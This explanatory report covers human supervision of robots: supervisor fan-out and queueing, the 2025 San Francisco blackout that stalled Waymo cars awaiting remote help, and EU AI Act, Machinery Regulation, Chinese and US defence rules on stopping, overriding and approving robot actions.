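Neglect time is how long a robot can work properly without attention, and interaction time is how long a person takes to help it. If a robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the person can help ten others while it works, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is 11. If the robot works for only 2 minutes before needing 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 3.

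The food-sorting arm asked for help at 58% of its steps, or once every 1.7 steps. If each step and each answer took a minute, one person could supervise about 2.7 such arms. With the simpler rule, the figure would be 2.4, so the reduction in questions from KnowNo would hardly change the staffing. Faster answers would help much more. If the person needed only ten seconds to choose between two plates, they could supervise about 11 arms. Questions with a few clear options are therefore valuable even if the robot asks just as often.

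The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. Suppose 11 robots each work for an average of 10 minutes and then need an average of 1 minute of help, with both times varying at random. In a standard queueing model, a robot waits about two minutes on average for the person, and between two and three robots are standing still at any moment. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute.

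Even this is optimistic if the robots share a building. When a hospital lift breaks down, every robot that needs it may ask for help at once. If all 11 ask, the last one waits ten minutes.

Experiments with robots that use language models have been much smaller. *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave each robot in a team its own language model and used another to divide up the work. If the models disagreed about which robot should do what after a problem, the system referred the question to a human supervisor, who could answer only "yes" or "no". In simulated tasks for teams of three or more robots, the success rate was 92.4% with the supervisor and 88.2% without. It fell to 76.6% without either the supervisor or the robots' checks on their own assignments, so the automatic checks contributed more than the supervisor did.

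The supervisor was an expert on the simulation who always gave the right answer. Li and colleagues counted each answer as one step of the task, which doesn't show how long a person would need to understand the problem. They describe teams of dozens or hundreds of robots as an unsolved problem.

### A surge of questions in San Francisco

Waymo's driverless taxis, a much larger fleet, also ask a person for help when they are unsure. A remote worker answers the question but doesn't steer the car. The comparison is limited because the taxis are not robots driven by language models.

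On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer.

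In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to collect the car. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 cars stalled, but Waymo's figure is for stops,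 and many cars must have stopped more than once.

Most crossings went well. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But a few stuck cars can do a lot of harm. SFCTA reports that at least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Waymo's representative had described these cases to the regulator in January as a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

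### Why the answers were slow

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars per person, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that helping a car typically takes only seconds. If each request takes ten seconds, one person can handle 43 cars as long as each car drives for about seven minutes between requests, which seems easy on a normal day.

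These figures don't explain the backlog, however. If the cars had asked for help at all 7,000 dark traffic lights and each answer had taken ten seconds, the total would have been about 19 hours of work. About 20 people could have done that even if all the requests had arrived within one hour. Either the answers took much longer than usual, far fewer people were available, or the system distributed the requests badly.

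The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested the last of these as one possible cause, though he called it speculation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that poor handling of a queue can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed some Waymo cars blocking others. In such a jam, answering requests in the order they arrive can be useless, because the car at the front has to move before the cars behind it can.

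Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the staffing and the queue. But the cars were also designed to wait for an answer, and that design relied on answers coming quickly.

Outsiders can't check how close Waymo normally is to its limit. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to operating cars or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the senator questioned refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the neglect time. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said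 in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it said after the outage that it was adapting them to its present size. By the end of January, it had an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights, so that staff could respond sooner. It could also tell its cars that a region had lost power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. Waymo also told the city that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training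 and now sorted problems by priority.

Telling the cars about the power cut is a sensible change, because hundreds of their requests for help had the same cause and one person can confirm the outage for the whole fleet. But the change also removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic. Waymo didn't report in its filing how often a remote worker had told a car not to cross, so it is hard to judge how much safety that check provided.

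If a lift broke in a hospital with many robots, the software could group the robots' questions into one, and the supervisor could tell them all to use the other lift. If robots still had to queue for help, one blocking a corridor should get help before one standing in a storeroom, even if the robot in the storeroom asked first.

A robot also needs a safe place to wait. KnowNo's arm can stay still over a table until the person answers, but a car cannot wait safely in the middle of an intersection.

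## What the law requires: stop, override and approval

In the cases so far, whoever built or ran the robot decided whether it had to wait for a person. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, limits that choice, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. People must be able to stop and override such a system. With one exception, the Act doesn't require them to approve the system's actions beforehand.

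### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies these requirements to the table-clearing robot, although it might not actually be high-risk.

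| What the person must be able to do | On the table-clearing robot |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when something is wrong | Know that the vision software can't see inside a box |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Remember that a plan that looks fine may be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Realise that "box to the bin" means the medicine |
| Decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output | Delete that line, or send the box to the shelf |
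| Intervene, or halt it "in a safe state" | Stop the arm without dropping the box |

The power to override applies to any output, so on a robot it could cover a whole plan or a single movement. The power to reverse an output is less useful, because the effects of a robot's actions are often hard to undo.

Article 14 requires that the system stop in a safe state, which should rule out a stop that makes a humanoid fall on someone. But it sets no time limit for the stop, and it allows "a similar procedure" in place of a button. Taken alone, this wording might even allow the spoken stop on the arm in Bangkok, although that stop is delayed and needs an internet connection.

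The rule on over-reliance only requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The provider might try to meet it with a training course or an on-screen warning, without measuring how many errors people catch. Awareness may not be enough, since distrusting the automation didn't make pilots better at catching its errors.

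None of the five powers is a right to approve the robot's actions in advance. A robot that shows its plan, counts down and starts unless someone objects could comply with Article 14, and so could one that starts immediately, if the person overseeing it can stop it in time. However, the oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". If a robot can do serious harm faster than anyone can react, prior approval may be the only measure that meets this requirement. Article 14 can therefore make approval mandatory, but the provider has to work out when it does.

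### Two people for one kind of decision

The exception is remote biometric identification, recognising people from features such as their faces, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

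This exception supports the reading that Article 14 doesn't generally require approval, because the legislators stated the requirement where they wanted it. They also required both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. But the rule doesn't require them to have different information, so they may both make the same mistake.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

The AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because of what they are used for. Annex III lists these uses, which include remote biometric identification and recruitment but not clearing tables or carrying parcels.

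A robot is more likely to be classed as high-risk through product safety law, under Article 6(1). That article covers an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product also needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that handles only the non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or user assistance does not qualify.

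Software that detects people and halts the robot is clearly a safety component. A language-model planner is harder to classify. Its maker can argue that the planner is there for convenience and that separate software prevents collisions, whatever the plan. The preamble to the Omnibus supports this argument by stating that an AI system doesn't have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

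The argument works for a robot that stacks sponges but not for one that can start a metal press, because software that keeps the arm from hitting people won't keep the press from closing on a hand. Under the Omnibus, an AI system whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if its purpose is automation. It is less clear whether a bad plan counts as a malfunction, since nothing has broken when a model mistakes a full box of medicine for rubbish. But a definition that covered only crashes and faults would miss the errors that language models are most likely to make, so it makes more sense to count bad plans as malfunctions.

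A dangerous planner may still fall outside the high-risk category, because of the condition that the product must require outside assessment. For machines with AI, the EU requires that assessment mainly when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people. A planner that chooses which button to press can endanger someone without performing a safety function. To close this gap, legislators could make outside assessment depend on what the robot can do, for example whether it can operate other machines.

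### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, some of which had been due to apply from August 2026. It moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so Article 14 won't apply directly to robots that are high-risk because they are machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect it to the Machinery Regulation, a separate law on machine safety.

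EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change should generally spare manufacturers a second assessment of the same machine. It adds that the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new rules must provide protection consistent with the AI Act, but the Commission could still adapt the stop and override powers for particular kinds of machine. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object to the Commission's text.

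| System | Source of the oversight rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification and other listed uses | Article 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | Article 14 directly | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| All machinery the regulation covers | Requirements already in the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |

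Medical devices stayed directly under the AI Act. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that device makers still face overlapping obligations. Article 14 would apply directly to a surgical robot like SRT-H if a company sold it in the EU and its AI counted as high-risk.

If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk AI system before the AI Act's relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change, since the new one may produce different plans in the same room, but a company might call it a routine update. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

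### Stopping and starting under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require most machines to have an emergency stop. It exempts machines on which a stop wouldn't reduce the risk, and portable machines held or guided by hand. The stop must be available in every operating mode and must halt the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The rules for resetting and restarting resemble those in the international standard for emergency stops, so the Bangkok arm's restart on the word "okay" wouldn't be acceptable under the regulation either.

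Two other provisions matter for robots that hold things or balance. The manufacturer must pay particular attention to preventing the machine from dropping what it holds, which would help if the arm stopped while holding the medicine over the bin. The emergency stop can trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, so a humanoid could fold down before its power goes off. International standards don't yet describe how to do this safely.

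The rules on starting are the most relevant to plan approval. Normally, a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control. But in automatic mode, it may start, restart or change its operating conditions without anyone's intervention, "provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation". A robot that starts its own plans can therefore be legal, but its manufacturer must ensure that it does so safely.

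The regulation excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, specific equipment for amusement parks, and household appliances that come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. The table-clearing robot might be such an appliance. It would then fall under a part of the AI Act where Article 14 still applies directly to high-risk systems, but it probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because under the Omnibus an outside assessment needed only for radio interference doesn't make a product's AI high-risk. The robot's owner could end up with weaker rights to oversee it than a factory worker has, even though she has less training.

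### Explaining plans and supervising from a distance

Some requirements apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and this data must remain available for a year in case an authority asks for it.

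Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators what it plans to do and why, in a form they can understand. This is close to plan approval, but the machine doesn't have to wait for an answer. The regulation also sets no minimum time between the explanation and the movement, so the explanation could appear as the arm starts to move, leaving the owner of the medicine little chance to object.

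The European Union doesn't define "self-evolving" in the regulation. A robot that learns from its owner's spoken corrections, such as the one that packed bags, surely qualifies. A language model that stays the same after the robot is sold might not, although its plans may be just as hard to predict. A maker could then argue that the robot doesn't have to explain those plans. It would be better if the duty to explain depended on how freely the robot chooses its actions.

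"Defined task" is also vague for a general-purpose robot. Putting plates in a dishwasher is a defined task, but "help around the house" could include nearly anything. If manufacturers may define the task that broadly, the limit will prevent very little.

The regulation also requires designers to take account of fatigue and to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Designers therefore have a legal reason, in addition to the problem of approval fatigue, not to make safety depend on someone approving 200 nearly identical plans a day.

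For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation provides for a supervisor who watches remotely but not constantly. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and an alert if a dangerous situation is developing. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is off.

The supervisor can use this function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. Changing a delivery address or picking up a dropped bottle would need a separate control. A remotely driven machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if a set time passes without a signal confirming that the connection still works.

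The regulation also lets the supervisor command the machine only while the supervisor can see its surroundings, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting a machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor may most want one. The machine's own safety system has to cover this case, because the regulation requires that system to perform its safety functions without relying on the supervisor.

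### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose the hospital in the earlier medicine-delivery example is in the EU and buys its robot new in March 2027. The robot has an arm on a wheeled base. Software separate from the language model detects people and stops the robot before it hits them. As before, a nurse approves each trip, and someone at a desk supervises all the hospital's robots.

The robot is used for transport, so it is probably machinery, which has to meet the requirements in the table from the start. If its maker sold it as a device for treating patients, it might be a medical device instead, and Article 14 could apply directly from August 2028.

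| What happens | What the rules require | Does a person have to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is ready to leave the pharmacy | It may start by itself in automatic mode if this is safe | No |
| The arm catches a nurse's sleeve and she presses the emergency stop | The arm halts and stays halted | Someone must release the stop, and releasing it may not restart the arm |
| A visitor steps in front of the robot | Unless it works in a protected, enclosed area, it must detect people who could be at risk | No |
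| The connection to the supervisor's desk fails | The failure may not create a hazard, and the robot may not operate without its supervisory function | No |
| The model changes the destination from room 12 to room 15 | If the robot counts as self-evolving, it may have to tell its operators | No |

The hospital can still require the nurse to approve each trip and each change of room, but that is its own decision. The wheels and the arm also come under partly different rules, because the regulation's section on emergency stops doesn't apply to driving, which has its own requirements for braking and stopping. A single red button that safely stops both would be easier to use, because a nurse whose sleeve is caught in the gripper wouldn't have to choose between two buttons.

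The wrong medicine can injure a patient, so there is a strong argument that the robot's planner is a safety component. That argument would be weaker if ordinary software compared the package with the patient's wristband and kept the compartment locked unless they matched. A bad plan could still send the robot to the wrong room, but it couldn't give anyone the wrong medicine. This design would be safer for patients and might also reduce the maker's legal obligations.

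Even if the planner counted as high-risk, the nurse would not automatically have the right to approve each plan. The rules due by August 2028 should ensure that people can stop the robot and override its choice of room. The maker's risk assessment will probably still determine whether the robot must ask for approval before acting.

Face recognition could bring a stricter rule. If the robot found patients by comparing the faces it passed with photographs in the hospital's records, this would probably be remote biometric identification. The machinery exemption wouldn't exempt the system, because it would be high-risk under the list of uses. From 2 December 2027, two people would have to confirm an identification before the hospital acted on it, for example by letting the robot hand over the package. The two-person rule wouldn't apply if the robot only checked that a patient was who they claimed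 to be. The law also wouldn't require anyone to approve a change to the room on a medicine delivery.

### China's proposals for humanoid robots

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed developing a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on, and they could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. Users could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

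Turning off the emotional mode might end an affectionate conversation while the robot keeps carrying a pan of hot oil. A frightened user could press that control instead of the one that stops the robot, so the two should look and feel different.

The state news agency Xinhua reports that the ministry proposed separate standards for mechanical and electrical safety at the same time. Requirements for stopping movement would fit better in those standards, but Xinhua gives their titles and not what they require, so it is unclear whether they would include an emergency stop.

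The ethics proposal would require users to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. This is a form of mandatory approval, which Article 14's general rule does not impose. If the standard defined intimate contact to include washing or lifting, a care robot might have to ask many times a day, and patients might start agreeing without thinking. The standard would also have to settle who can confirm for a patient with severe dementia.

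The proposal is only a plan to write a standard. The ministry invited public comment on nine planned standards from 3 to 9 December, and the Russian site 72news.ru reports that each is scheduled to take 18 months to draft. If the work starts soon and stays on schedule, the standards could be ready around mid-2028, shortly before the EU's deadline for high-risk AI in machinery.

### Human judgement over the use of force

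The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines designed for military or police use. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the department's policy for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a person doesn't have to approve every attack. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The officials approve a type of weapon, and a commander decides where and when to use it. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing.
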